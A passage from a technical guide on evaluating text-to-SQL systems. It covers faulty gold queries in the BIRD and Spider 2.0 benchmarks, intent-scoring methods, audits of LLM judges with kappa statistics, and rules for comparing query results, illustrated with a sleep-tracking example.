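Language models can produce hundreds of test questions in an afternoon, and evaluators can ensure that each has a reference answer by writing the query before the question. *GRAMMAR* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2024) generates query templates, fills them with values from the database and has a model phrase each query in several ways. If a system answers some phrasings correctly and fails others, the wording is causing the failures, not the underlying query. A database with 11 rows yielded 198 questions this way, but questions phrased from the same query share any error in it, so they are not independent tests.

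Questions written from a query also tend to be as precise as the query. The deep-sleep query contains the dates 23 November and 3 December. A model translating it back into English might well write "the nights from 23 November", and the question then wouldn't test whether the pipeline can interpret "this week".

Model-written questions need human checking. For the official-statistics benchmark, GPT-4.1 drafted a question for each generated query, and four experts from Statistics Netherlands accepted, rejected or rewrote every draft. The Dutch drafts needed more work than the English ones, often because they left out part of the query or asked for something the result didn't contain. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,080 questions, 180 for each of six databases. People then selected the ones that were realistic and truly ambiguous, and the finished benchmark had 101.

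Logs show how users ask questions, including the vague phrases and missing dates that cause intent failures. But as Li and colleagues point out, logged questions come without reference answers, so someone has to write the gold queries. Logs can also contain private information, and they under-represent questions that users stopped asking because the system handled them badly. It makes sense to take the wording and mix of question types from logs where they exist, and to use model-written questions to fill gaps such as rare joins or missing data. The team should report results for the two groups separately, since a high score on generated questions may not carry over to real ones.

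### How often published gold queries are wrong

Even carefully built benchmarks contain many faulty reference answers. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and colleagues, 2026) audited BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD with 498 distinct questions, and the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions that had public gold queries.

They worked in three steps:

1. An AI agent called SAR-Agent, running OpenAI's o3 model, examined every question and its gold query. It wrote small checking queries, ran them on the database, chose the next check from the results and finally reported whether the gold query was right and the question clear.
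2. Two of the researchers independently checked each example that the agent had flagged, and all four discussed any disagreement. They ran further queries and looked up specialist terms in outside sources.
3. The researchers searched other questions on the same databases for mistakes they had already seen. For BIRD, they also added 161 errors that experts at the company Arcwise had reported earlier.

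On BIRD Mini-Dev, the agent flagged 274 questions, and the researchers confirmed errors in 228. The final count was 263, an error rate of 52.8%. Of the 35 added, 23 were Arcwise's cases that the agent had missed, and the other 12 must have come from the search for repeated mistakes. On Spider 2.0-Snow, the agent flagged 79 questions, the researchers confirmed errors in 70, and the final count was 76 of 121, or 62.8%.

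Jin and colleagues sorted the errors into four patterns. One question can show several, so the counts add up to more than the totals:

| Pattern | BIRD Mini-Dev (263 faulty) | Spider 2.0-Snow (76 faulty) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query contradicts the question | 77 | 37 | The question excludes the ends of a range, but the query includes them |
| The query misreads the schema or the data | 152 | 44 | An event has several budget rows, and the query doesn't add them up |
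| The domain knowledge is wrong | 28 | 9 | The annotator equates grades 1 to 12 with "K-12", which includes kindergarten |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 | Two tables have a column that could be the "doctor's diagnosis" |

These mistakes closely resemble the ones models make. The budget query fails because the annotator expected one row per event. The sleep query fails in a similar way when a second device logs the same night. In four Spider questions, the gold query ends the period at 00:00 on the last day, so it misses nearly all of that day's records.

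The two error rates include more than gold queries that return wrong data. They also count ambiguous questions, even if the gold query fits one sensible reading, and Jin and colleagues don't report how many questions were counted for ambiguity alone. They may also have missed some errors, because they did not review every question the agent passed. Other audits of BIRD have produced error rates from about 7% to 50%, depending on the method and the definition. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, checked a random 200 of the 1,534 questions in BIRD's full development set (the public part that researchers use for testing) and found 68 errors, or 34%.

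### How the corrections changed the results

To see whether these errors matter, Jin and colleagues drew 100 random questions from BIRD's development set and corrected the faults they found in 48 of them. They changed 41 gold queries, the wording of 19 questions, and 17 evidence texts. In six cases they also changed the data, because a faulty query happened to return the right result. For example, one gold query sorted lap times as text, which puts 11 minutes before 2 minutes, so they added an 11-minute lap to make the query return a wrong result. The changed watch reading in the sleep record serves the same purpose.

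They then ran 16 open-source agents on the original and corrected versions. Accuracy rose for 12 agents and fell for four. CHESS gained the most, rising from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. Contextual-SQL fell from first to seventh, and OpenSearch-SQL from second to eleventh. Agents moved five places on average and nine at most. The ranking on the corrected questions correlated only weakly with the original one (0.32, where 1 means the same order).

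The size of these moves should be treated with caution. Each question in a 100-question test is worth a full point, so a handful of corrections can reorder agents with similar scores. Some agents may also have improved because the reworded questions were clearer, rather than because their old marks were wrong. The researchers also revised each example to try to reach agreement with SAR-Agent, and this might favour systems that read questions the way o3 does.

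In 12 cases, CHESS went from wrong to right when the researchers changed only the gold query. In 11 of them, the query CHESS had written for the original test already matched the corrected gold query. Errors in gold queries can also raise a system's score. SFT CodeS-15B, an older model, dropped from 56% to 52% after the corrections. On two of the questions it lost, it had made the same mistake as the annotator, counting duplicates more than once.

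### What the benchmarks' makers have fixed since

Both benchmarks have changed since the audit. Jin and colleagues used the first version of BIRD Mini-Dev, which BIRD updated on 4 July 2025. On 6 November 2025, BIRD's maintainers released a new version of the full development set, after five PhD researchers led a review of every question. According to BIRD's project page, an earlier clean-up in September 2023 raised GPT-4's score from 46.35% to 49.15% with no change to the model.

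The November 2025 review left unchanged 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues had found, so at least 23.5% of their 200 questions were still faulty. They estimate that about 37% of the new version is wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 43%. That figure depends on an automatic detector, which they calibrated on the hand-checked sample. Their estimate for an earlier version was 39%, and the difference is too small to show an improvement.

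Other groups have made their own corrected copies of BIRD. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes one with changes to 412 questions, 27% of the development set. For *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (2026), researchers accepted 1,193 questions because three language models agreed on them, and corrected faulty references among the rest. This saves a lot of reading but can leave errors that the models and the annotator share. Because several versions now exist, anyone who quotes a BIRD score needs to name the version used.

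The 62.8% figure for Spider 2.0-Snow applies to the gold queries as of 20 August 2025. XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, fixed its scoring software and refreshed the leaderboard on 29 October 2025, and Jin and colleagues note that the gold queries changed the same day. The update did not resolve every problem, since Emergence AI's tests found the changed data and withdrawn databases in April 2026.

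Leaderboard scores have meanwhile climbed. The top score on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* leaderboard for the Snowflake version was 90.31% on 31 May 2026, and Zhou and colleagues reported in October 2026 that the best BIRD scores were above 80%. These scores measure agreement with the reference answers, including the faulty ones. XLANG Lab has also published Spider's gold answers, so developers can tune a system to them. On BIRD, Zhou and colleagues calculate that gaps of less than about five points between two systems could come from reference errors alone. They assume the worst case, in which correcting each faulty question raises one system's score and lowers the other's, independently of the other questions.

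### How a wrong gold query distorts staged scores

Suppose the person who writes the gold query for the sleep question forgets the line that picks the device. The stored result for this week is then 78. The pipeline includes the line and returns the correct answer, 80, but gets D = 0. If the evaluator judges intent by comparing the two queries, the device filter looks like an unwanted addition, and I also falls to 0. R and F stay at 1 because neither depends on the gold query. From these scores, the team would look for a fault in the query-writing step, even though that step worked correctly.

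A separate intent statement makes the mistake visible. It specifies one device per night, so the pipeline's query passes I and fails D. A subtle fault in the pipeline's query can produce the same result, but the result is still a good reason to check the reference. A query that fails I and passes D is also a good reason to check it. This happens if both queries leave out the device line, and the pipeline then gets credit for repeating the annotator's mistake.

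### Reviewing disagreements before blaming the system

*NL2SQLBench* recommends that a person check queries that run but don't match the reference, because its researchers found that many of these cases point to annotation errors. In tests with SpotIt, a formal tool for comparing queries, the gold query was also often the wrong one. A review can follow these steps:

1. Rerun the gold query on the frozen copy with the fixed date. If it no longer returns the stored result, repair the test setup before looking at the pipeline.
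2. Show a reviewer both queries and the intent statement without revealing which query is the reference. Otherwise the word "gold" may decide the matter.
3. Test the point on which the queries differ. Count the rows per night to find duplicates, list the first and last dates to check the period, and look up any specialist definition outside the benchmark.
4. Have a second person judge the case independently, and send disagreements to someone who knows the data well. Zhou and colleagues' two reviewers agreed on 86% of their questions, so a single opinion is not enough for hard cases.
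5. Record one of the verdicts below and make the matching change.
6. After correcting a gold query, search for the same mistake in other questions on that database. Then give the test set a new version number and rescore every system on it.

| Verdict | Change to make |
|---|---|
| The pipeline's query is wrong | Keep the failure |
| The gold query is wrong | Correct the query and its result, then rescore |
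| Both are wrong | Correct the reference and keep the failure |
| Both fit the question | Accept both, or state the convention in the prompt |
| The data match but the comparison rejects them | Fix the comparison rule |
| The data or the database system has changed | Restore the frozen copy, or remove the question |

When there are too many disagreements for a person to read, other models can help decide which to review first. Zhou and colleagues had four models from three companies answer each BIRD question, and flagged the reference if more than half of the usable results contradicted it. On their random sample, this simple vote caught 88% of the faulty references, and 71% of its flags were correct. Their full system, which learns when each model is reliable, caught 91%, and 81% of its flags were correct. Both are accurate enough to prioritize human review, but if a team changed its reference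 queries based on the simple vote alone, about three in ten changes would be mistaken.

The reviewers should also read a random sample of the questions that the pipeline passed. A team that reviews only failures will miss answers wrongly marked as passes, so its corrections can only raise the score. In Jin and colleagues' re-test, the corrections turned an average of 16.4 failures per agent into passes, but also turned 8 passes into failures.

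## Scoring whether the query asks what the user asked

Intent needs its own score because a query can return the right rows by coincidence. *ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from BIRD: "How many accounts have running contracts in Branch location 1?" The generated query counted loans instead of accounts. Its total matched the gold result on the test data, but would be too high if any account held two loans. Human experts accepted the query, while the automatic judge that the paper was testing rejected it.

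An evaluator has to decide how to treat such cases before scoring starts. If the database will keep changing, a query that is right only for today's rows should fail on intent, as fault (b) does when its week extends to Sunday.

Evaluators can score whether a query matches the user's intent by comparing it with a gold query, comparing it with a specification taken from the question, or having a language model judge it.

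### Comparing the query with a gold query

In clause-level matching, software lists the tables, measured columns, filters and groupings in the generated query and the gold query, then counts the items that appear in both. As with table selection, precision is the share of the generated query's items that the gold query also has, and recall is the share of the gold query's items that the generated query has. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

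The gold query for the deep-sleep question has three filters: the device is the mattress sensor, the night is on or after 23 November, and the night is before 3 December. The three queries below differ from it only in their filters, so they get full marks for everything else:

| Generated query | Precision | Recall | Filter F1 | Right intent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the period "on or before 2 December" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Yes |
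| (b) Ends the period "before 7 December" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | No |
| (c) Has no device filter | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | No |

The first query is correct because `Night` holds whole dates and "on or before 2 December" selects the same nights as "before 3 December". It still gets the same score as fault (b) and a lower score than fault (c).

Software can remove some of these differences by rewriting both queries in a standard form, but a query language offers many ways to ask for the same thing. In SQL, a join can replace a nested query, and grouping can replace a command that removes duplicates. Zeng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Taming SQL Complexity*, tested string and clause matching on 77 pairs of queries from Dataverse, Microsoft's business data platform. The matching recognised 31 of the 56 pairs that people had judged equivalent and accepted none that they had judged different. A match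 is therefore good evidence that a query is right, but a mismatch is only weak evidence that it is wrong. Pei and colleagues compared several metrics with expert verdicts on 585 generated queries. Exact matching agreed with the experts in 28% of cases, and a method that compares the queries' normalised structure agreed in 36%. Formal tools and extra test databases can settle some of the remaining cases.

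The choice of formula also affects the score. Pei and colleagues' "component match" divides the number of matching clauses by the number in the reference query. This measures only recall, so an extra clause in the generated query, such as an unrequested row limit, doesn't lower the score. Muzammil and colleagues instead score KQL filters by dividing the number of items the two queries share by the number of distinct items in either. In one of their examples, the reference query filters emails by time, threat type and policy, and the generated query omits the policy. The generated query scores 2/3 for filter columns and 1 for tables.

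The penalty for extra filters can lower the scores of a model that writes fuller queries. When GPT-5 received schema information and examples, its share of schema-valid queries rose from 70% to 86%, but its table score fell from 0.70 to 0.28 and its filter-column score from 0.40 to 0.11. Muzammil and colleagues attribute part of this pattern to the terse reference queries. They also note that Gemini 2.0 Flash had an advantage on these scores because it wrote the examples in the prompts and so tended to follow their conventions.

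### Separate scores for measures and filters

Clause-level scores are more useful for diagnosis than for deciding whether a query passes. LOCuST, the benchmark in *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics*, scores measures (the figures a query retrieves, such as pupil numbers) separately from dimension codes (the category values that select them, such as "primary schools" or "2003"). A parser lists the columns and filter values in each query and looks them up in a catalogue of the tables' contents. If a query uses a dimension column without filtering on it, every code in that column counts as selected.

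The measure F1 and dimension F1 compare these lists with the gold query's. A third score, the observation F1, pools them:

- Precision = (shared measures + shared codes) ÷ (all measures and codes in the generated query)
- Recall = (shared measures + shared codes) ÷ (all measures and codes in the gold query)

The observation F1 is zero if the two queries have no measure in common.

With `Device` and `Night` as the sleep table's dimensions, the gold query has one measure, `DeepMinutes`, and two codes, the mattress sensor and 23 November. Its other date, 3 December, doesn't count because the table has no such night. The query with fault (c) lacks the device code, so its measure F1 is 1, its dimension F1 is 0.67 and its observation F1 is 0.80. From these scores, the team can correctly tell that the fault is in the filters. The query with fault (b) gets 1 on all three, because its wrong date,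 7 December, isn't in the table either. Dividing the total by seven instead of taking an average wouldn't change the scores either.

The LOCuST paper acknowledges that observation F1 doesn't check ranges or calculations. Of the queries that ran and had a perfect observation F1, only 76% returned all the right numbers.

The scores did show where current models go wrong. When given the correct tables, GPT 6 scored 0.92 on both measure F1 and dimension F1 for the English questions, but its execution accuracy was only 10%. Much of that gap came from how the results were laid out. For 17–53% of questions, depending on the run, the query selected the right data and returned the right numbers but still failed the comparison, typically because its columns differed from those in the gold result.

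Filters caused more errors than measures. Measures were missing from 8–16% of English queries, and all four models left out an expected dimension more often than a measure. In most queries scored as missing a filter, the model had included the filter but used a wrong code. All four models chose wrong dimensions on the same 45 of 307 English questions. A team that sees this pattern should first check the question wording and code descriptions, since changing the model is unlikely to help.

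An average F1 score doesn't show how many queries are fully correct. Questions that required a calculation over two joined tables had an average observation F1 of 0.51 in the full pipeline, but none of the answers was fully correct. Both tables held the same measure, so a query that used only one of them still selected most of the expected codes. To score intent as yes or no, the evaluator can pass queries that match the gold query in every part, including ranges and calculations, and send the rest to a person or a judge.

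### Comparing the query with the question

For live questions, which have no gold queries, Arif and Singh (2026), in *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems*, propose a framework called STEF. It needs only the user's question, the pipeline's own rewording of that question, and the generated SQL. It does not use the schema or run the query. A language model does the following:

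1. It lists what the question calls for: outputs, calculations, filters and groupings.
2. It lists the same parts of the SQL, plus any sorting and row limit.
3. It aligns the two lists. Rules keep it from penalising common harmless additions, such as a default sort order or a limit of 1,000 rows or more.
4. It puts the filters into one of four classes.
5. It gives an overall verdict on the query and a confidence between 0 and 1.

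The filter class and the verdict each earn up to five points:

| Filters | Points | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully applied | 5 | Correct | 5 |
| Fully applied, with extras | 4 | Likely correct | 3 |
| Partially applied | 3 | Potentially incorrect | 2 |
| Not applied | 0 | Incorrect | 0 |

A query with extra filters gets one point back if the team has listed those filters as acceptable. The point total is multiplied by ten to give a score out of 100. That score is multiplied by 1 if the confidence is at least 0.85, by 0.8 if it is at least 0.65 but below 0.85, and by 0.5 if it is lower.

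Suppose the model's confidence is high for the deep-sleep queries. For fault (b), it might rate the filters as partially applied and the query as potentially incorrect, which gives 50. For fault (c), the question doesn't mention devices, so no filter appears to be missing and the query can score 100. The correct query filters on the device, which counts as an extra filter, so it scores 90, or 100 if the team has listed that filter as acceptable. Either way, the correct query can't score higher than the one that mixes two devices. Under STEF's rules, a team can allow a filter that the question doesn't mention but can't require one.

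The score can also miss errors the pipeline makes when it rewords the question. If the pipeline wrongly rewrites "this week" as "30 November to 6 December", those dates can enter the list of what the question calls for, and the faulty query will then match the list. Arif and Singh present checking the rewording as one of their contributions, but their formula has no term for it.

The composite score also mixes evidence that should stay separate. A query with the right filters scores 50 whether the verdict is a confident "Incorrect" or an unsure "Correct". If the model is unsure about an "Incorrect" verdict, the score falls to 25, so the query looks worse when the model doubts that it is wrong.

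The published evidence doesn't show whether the scores are accurate. Arif and Singh report mean scores of 87.4, 82.1 and 91.3 for three unnamed agents. They say they set the confidence thresholds using developers' labels, but they give no figures for how well STEF's scores agree with human judgments. The agent that scored 91.3 may write better queries than the one that scored 82.1, or the evaluating model may be more likely to approve its queries for other reasons.

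The separate lists are still worth keeping because a team can act on a finding like "no filter for the period". On a test set, the evaluator can improve the method by using the human-written intent statement instead of the model's reading of the question. The statement for the sleep question specifies one device per night, so the query with fault (c) would fail. It also has an entry for the comparison, which STEF's lists lack.

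Simple rules can add lightweight checks on live traffic. For example, Zhou and colleagues' auditing system checks whether a "how many" question led to a count and whether "top" followed by a number led to a row limit.

### How well one deployed judge agreed with people

An LLM judge can recognise equivalent queries that clause matching rejects, but its verdicts need checking too. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) audited a judge that was already in use. Their pipeline, SynCA, generates test questions and queries about a table of 604,146 telecom customers. Several models write a query for each question, and the pipeline compares the results. GPT-4o mini then judged whether the surviving query fitted the question, using the schema, the question, the query and the first ten rows of the result. Liu and colleagues call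 a fitting query "faithful", but in this report's terms they were scoring intent, not the written answer.

The audit began after analysts noticed that the judge was rejecting plausible queries for poor reasons. Two of the researchers then labelled 234 queries, drawn mostly from those the judge had flagged. They found 192 good and 42 bad. The published error rates give these counts:

| | People: good | People: bad | Total |
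|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passed the query | 44 | 6 | 50 |
| Judge flagged the query | 148 | 36 | 184 |
| Total | 192 | 42 | 234 |

The judge wrongly flagged 148 of the 192 good queries, or 77.1%. It agreed with people on 80 of the 234 queries, or 34%. Simple agreement is a poor measure, though, because a judge that passed every query would have agreed on 82% without detecting any bad ones.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

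κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. A judge that passed everything would get exactly 0. Chance agreement depends on how often each side gives each verdict. The judge passed 50/234 of the queries and people passed 192/234, so unrelated verdicts would both be "good" in about 17.5% of cases and both "bad" in about 14.1%, making chance agreement 31.6%. Observed agreement was 34.2%, so κ = (0.342 − 0.316) ÷ (1 − 0.316), or about 0.04.

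On a further 200 queries, described as a uniform random sample, the same judge reached 0.42. Its score was lower on the first set partly because that set concentrated on queries it had flagged, so the 77.1% is not its false-flag rate in everyday use. The 0.42 may not represent everyday use either. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, had rated 140 of the 200 queries as good, 20 as having a minor issue and 40 as bad. Random sampling rarely produces such round numbers, and bad ratings make up 20% of the sample but only about 10% of the pool. The researchers may have drawn a fixed number of queries from each rating group.

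### Why the judge rejected good queries

Liu and colleagues attribute 98 of the 148 false flags (66%) to one mistake. The table's income column contains the values A, B, C, D, E and z, along with some blanks. E means "other" and z means "not provided", and both are legitimate. When these values appeared among the ten result rows, the judge treated only A to D as valid grades and rejected the query for including the others, although the question did not require their removal. The 66% share is uncertain because the second coder, which found only 68% of the cases Liu and colleagues had labelled this way, was GPT-4o mini, the model under audit.

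A judge of the sleep queries could make a similar mistake and reject a correct query because it compares three nights from this week with seven from last week.

The researchers tried four changes to the prompt:

| Prompt | Kappa | Good queries flagged | Bad queries missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.04 | 77% | 14% |
| Reason step by step | 0.32 | 4% | 71% |
| Explicit definition of a bad query | 0.33 | 11% | 58% |
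| No result rows | 0.37 | 7% | 60% |
| Flag only if the query breaks a stated condition | 0.23 | 7% | 74% |

Removing the result rows helped most and corrected 93 of the 98 false flags about grades. But every change made the judge miss far more bad queries. Without the result rows, it missed about 25 of the 42. A team that relies on the judge to stop faulty queries would therefore benefit little from the better kappa.

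### Replacing the judge and combining several

Changing the model worked better than changing the prompt:

| Judge | Kappa, 234 hard cases | Kappa, 200 further cases | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.04 | 0.42 | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.63 | 0.67 | $1.30 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.72 | 0.94 | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 | $30 |

To compare Qwen with Opus, the team labelled 96 queries on which the two disagreed. Qwen was right on 57 and Opus on 39, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.08). The team chose Qwen for routine work because running it on their own hardware is cheap.

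Combining GPT-4o mini with the better judge, GPT-5.4 mini, made the results worse. Flagging a query only when both models flagged it gave a kappa of 0.57, compared with 0.63 for GPT-5.4 mini alone. Flagging it when either model did lowered kappa to 0.07, because all of GPT-4o mini's false flags counted. The two models disagreed on 154 queries, and GPT-5.4 mini was right on 142 of them, so GPT-4o mini could have corrected it on only 12.

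Combining the three stronger judges raised kappa to 0.79, but only on the 89.7% of queries where all three agreed, and people had to decide the rest. A majority vote on every query gave a kappa of 0.73, barely above Qwen's 0.72, so the gain came from leaving difficult cases to people. If GPT-4o mini had also been required to agree, only 29% of the queries could have been decided automatically.

### Auditing BIRD's financial questions with the same judges

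Liu and colleagues also ran the four judges on the gold queries for BIRD's 106 financial questions. At least one judge flagged 65 of the queries. They classified 27 of these as real errors, 16 as ambiguous questions and 22 as false flags. In one error, the question asks about 2 September 1998 but the gold query filters on 20 August 1997. In another, the question asks for the oldest person but the query returns the youngest. An independent annotator confirmed 23 of the 27 errors, so 22–25% of the 106 gold queries appear to be wrong.

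An earlier human audit, *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL* (2024), found errors in 52 of the same 106 questions. It also counted faults in the questions themselves, including spelling mistakes, which explains part of the difference. Liu and colleagues checked only the flagged queries, so they would have missed any error that all four judges passed. Qwen caught 85% of the 27 errors they found, but its rate in a full audit would therefore probably be lower.

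The judges' error rates varied by database. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly flagged 4.7% of good queries in the telecom set but 17% in BIRD. Qwen's rate doubled to 7.5%, and Opus's rose from 1.6% to 7.5%. A judge therefore needs another check before a team uses it on a new database.

### What to show the judge

Some judges score much higher because their task is easier. In *AgentNLQ* (2026), a judge compared each generated result with the gold result and agreed with a person on 104 of the 106 financial questions, a kappa of about 0.96. But comparing two tables is closer to scoring data correctness than intent, and the judge was given only the first 500 characters of each. The person also reviewed verdicts the judge had already given, which makes agreement more likely. Errors in the gold result also carry over to such a judge's verdicts.

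Pei and colleagues use the gold query to challenge a model's judgment of the generated query, rather than as the standard for correctness. If the two queries return different data, a model first decides whether the generated query answers the question, without seeing the gold query. If the model accepts it, a second step uses the gold query to check whether the differences come from a mistake in the generated query, an ambiguous question or an error in the gold query. If the results match, the method goes straight to the second step, which checks whether the generated query is right only by coincidence. Fault (b) would reach this step, where comparing the two queries could reveal the wrong end date.

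With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, the full method reached a kappa of 0.80 on the 585 expert-labelled queries. Without the second step it reached 0.61, and an existing method that uses the gold query as its reference reached 0.57. Execution accuracy had a kappa of 0.26. These figures may overstate how well the judges agree with experts, because Pei and colleagues kept only cases on which two experts agreed, which probably removed many of the hardest ones. The result also depends on the model, as the full method reached 0.64 with DeepSeek-R1.

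The method gives zero to any query that doesn't run, so an evaluator who scores intent separately from R should skip that rule.

Rewriting queries before judging whether they are equivalent can also make a model worse at recognizing pairs that differ. Zeng and colleagues had a model convert nested queries into joins and simulate running both queries on a small database. Correct verdicts rose from 49 to 76 on 80 equivalent pairs but fell from 72 to 67 on 80 non-equivalent pairs.

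The judge should answer four yes-or-no questions based on the intent statement, one each for the measure, filters, period and comparison. I equals 1 only if all four answers are yes. For fault (b), only the period should get a no, and for fault (c), only the filters. A graded scale can understate a serious fault. *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (2025) uses a scale from 1 to 5 and also asks which table, column, filter, calculation or join is wrong. A score of 4 covers queries with "trivial" flaws, and the example given is an incorrect date filter. Fault (b) could therefore score 4, although a wrong period can reverse the answer to the sleep question.

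### Choosing a method and checking a judge

The best method depends on what reference material exists and how the team will use the score:

| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| A test set with gold queries and intent statements | Pass full clause matches, then use a judge with the four questions and the gold query as a challenge |
| Finding out which parts of queries go wrong | Separate F1 scores for measures, filters and tables |
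| Comparing versions of one pipeline | A structural score for quick checks, with a judge on the versions that matter |
| Live questions without gold queries | A judge or extracted specification, with the date and conventions supplied |
| A small test, or costly mistakes | People read every query |

Structural scores may be good enough for comparing versions. In *Beyond the Harness* (2026), a structural similarity score ranked different set-ups of a system in the same order as an LLM judge, although only the judge gave credit for equivalent queries. But the team can't tell from a ranking how many queries are right.

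Before relying on a judge, a team can check it as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of queries and a separate sample of hard cases, such as those on which two judges disagree. Report the results separately, because only the random sample estimates everyday performance.
2. Have two people label each query without seeing the judge's verdict, and calculate the kappa between them. Liu and colleagues' two annotators reached 0.87 on their 200 cases. If people can't agree, the intent statements or conventions need work first.
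3. Count the good queries that the judge flags and the bad ones it misses, and report both rates next to kappa. GPT-5.4 mini reached 0.63 on the hard cases but missed 36% of the bad queries. The two rates are also needed to correct a pass rate for the judge's errors.
4. Make sure that the sample contains enough bad queries. With 42 of them, the 95% confidence interval for Qwen's kappa ran from 0.59 to 0.83, too wide to separate it from Opus.
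5. Read the judge's reasons for its false flags. If many share a cause, remove the input that triggers them, then measure the missed bad queries again.
6. Record the exact model version and prompt with every score. Repeat the check when the model, prompt or schema changes.

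## Scoring the data that come back

The intent score depends on the query, while the data score (D) depends only on the rows that the database returns. Software can do most of the work, because each test question has a gold result to compare the rows with. The standard measure is execution accuracy. If question *i* of *N* has the gold result *Tᵢ\** and the generated query returns *Tᵢ*, then:

Execution accuracy = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ match(*Tᵢ*, *Tᵢ\**)

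Here match is 1 if the two results agree, and 0 if they differ or the generated query fails to run. D uses the same comparison but excludes queries that failed to run, so execution accuracy equals the executable query rate times D's pass rate.

The formula doesn't define when two results agree. *SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) gives BIRD's default rule: two results match if every row in either one also appears in the other. This treats a result as a set, so repeated rows don't matter. Suppose the user asks, "Which nights this week have records?" The gold result lists three dates. A query that doesn't account for the second device lists each date twice, and BIRD's rule passes it. A comparison that counts repeats, like the one Rao and colleagues used in the Chicago experiments, would fail it.

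Ideally, two queries would match only if they returned the same result on every possible database. No program can decide this for all SQL queries, so evaluators compare the results on one database. Correct results can fail this comparison because they look different from the gold result, and a wrong query can pass if it happens to return the same result as the gold query on the test data.

### Right results that fail

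Serrao and colleagues describe three common causes of false fails in business data. The generated query may name a column `total_revenue` when the gold query names it `revenue`. It may round $1,234,567.89 to $1,234,568. And if neither query sorts its rows, the database can return them in any order. A fourth cause, often the largest, is extra columns.

The effect can be large, as a test of OpenMeter shows. OpenMeter answers questions about electricity smart meters. Martín-Abellán and Kröll (2026), in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data*, wrote 62 questions with gold queries for about 7.5 million rows of readings from one industrial partner. They used 13 questions to refine their prompts and kept 49 for the test. They ran each version of the system five times with a small model (9 billion parameters), which fits on a local graphics card, and five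 times with a large one (397 billion) in the cloud. They compared the results in three ways:

- The strict comparison requires the same number of columns in the same order and the same row contents, with a tolerance of 0.01 for numbers.
- The partial comparison lets the columns come in any order.
- The relaxed comparison also ignores column names and allows extra columns, as long as the number of rows is right and some selection of columns matches the gold result.

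| Version of OpenMeter | Strict | Partial | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, one agent | 24.5% | 25.3% | 32.7% |
| Small model, several agents with domain knowledge and retries | 32.2% | 33.9% | 42.4% |
| Large model, one agent | 36.7% | 37.1% | 54.7% |
| Large model, several agents with domain knowledge | 38.0% | 38.8% | 54.3% |

With the large model, the single agent produced 245 outputs over the five runs. The percentages correspond to 90 passes under the strict comparison, 91 under the partial and 134 under the relaxed. The strict and partial counts are nearly equal, so column order hardly mattered. Martín-Abellán and Kröll attribute the increase under the relaxed comparison to useful extra columns, such as the category each figure belongs to.

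The choice of comparison also changes which large-model version comes first. The multi-agent version leads by 1.3 points under the strict comparison, and the single-agent version leads by 0.4 under the relaxed one. Both gaps are smaller than the variation between runs, so the test doesn't show which design is better, although a team that looked at only one of the three scores might have concluded that it did.

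### What a relaxed comparison lets through

Renggli and colleagues point out that each relaxation keeps some right results from failing but lets some wrong results pass. Suppose the gold query for the sleep question returns one row with two columns, `ThisWeek` = 80 and `LastWeek` = 70. A faulty query swaps the weeks and returns `ThisWeek` = 70 and `LastWeek` = 80. A comparison that ignores column names and order passes the faulty query, because both results contain an 80 and a 70.

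The gold query used so far avoids this problem because it returns two rows, with "this week" and "last week" as values in a `Week` column. The labels are therefore part of the data, so the swapped result fails.

| Difference ignored | Harmless case | Wrong result that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Column names and order | `AverageDeep` and `avg_deep` hold the same figure | The two weeks' columns are swapped |
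| Extra columns | The query also returns the number of nights | The query returns several possible totals, one of them right |
| Row order | Last week comes before this week | The user asked for a ranking, and the order is wrong |
| Repeated rows | A list of the user's devices repeats each name | Three nights appear as six |
| Small numerical differences | One query rounds and the other doesn't | With a 2% tolerance, 81.6 from mixed devices passes for 80 |

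*ABISS* (2026), a benchmark for text-to-SQL systems that talk with their users, has a matching rule that fixes several of these problems. Both results must contain the same rows, each the same number of times. Each gold column must match the content of a different column in the generated result, which may also have extra columns. Row order matters only if the gold query sorts its result, and even then tied rows may come in any order. Numbers must agree to ten significant digits, so 81.6 doesn't match 80. The rule would still accept the single-row result with swapped weeks, because it doesn't compare column names.

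None of these rules allows for a different layout. A single row with one column per week holds the same facts as two labelled rows, but the row counts differ, so a correct query can fail even the relaxed comparison. Martín-Abellán and Kröll therefore had two domain experts each judge queries that ran but failed the relaxed comparison in at least three of the five runs. For the large single-agent version with retries, both experts accepted 9 of 24 such queries. Counting these as correct would raise its relaxed score on the 49 test questions from 53% to about 71%.

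The size of this correction is uncertain because the experts often disagreed. Across the four versions they reviewed, both experts accepted 25% to 37.5% of the rejected queries, while at least one accepted 70% to 100%. An LLM judge was stricter, accepting 7 of the same 24 queries and, for the small model, one of 20 where both experts had accepted six. Martín-Abellán and Kröll conclude that automatic scores understate how useful the queries are. That is probably right for their system, but a team that wants a corrected score needs a written rule for what the experts should accept.

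### Letting a model align the columns

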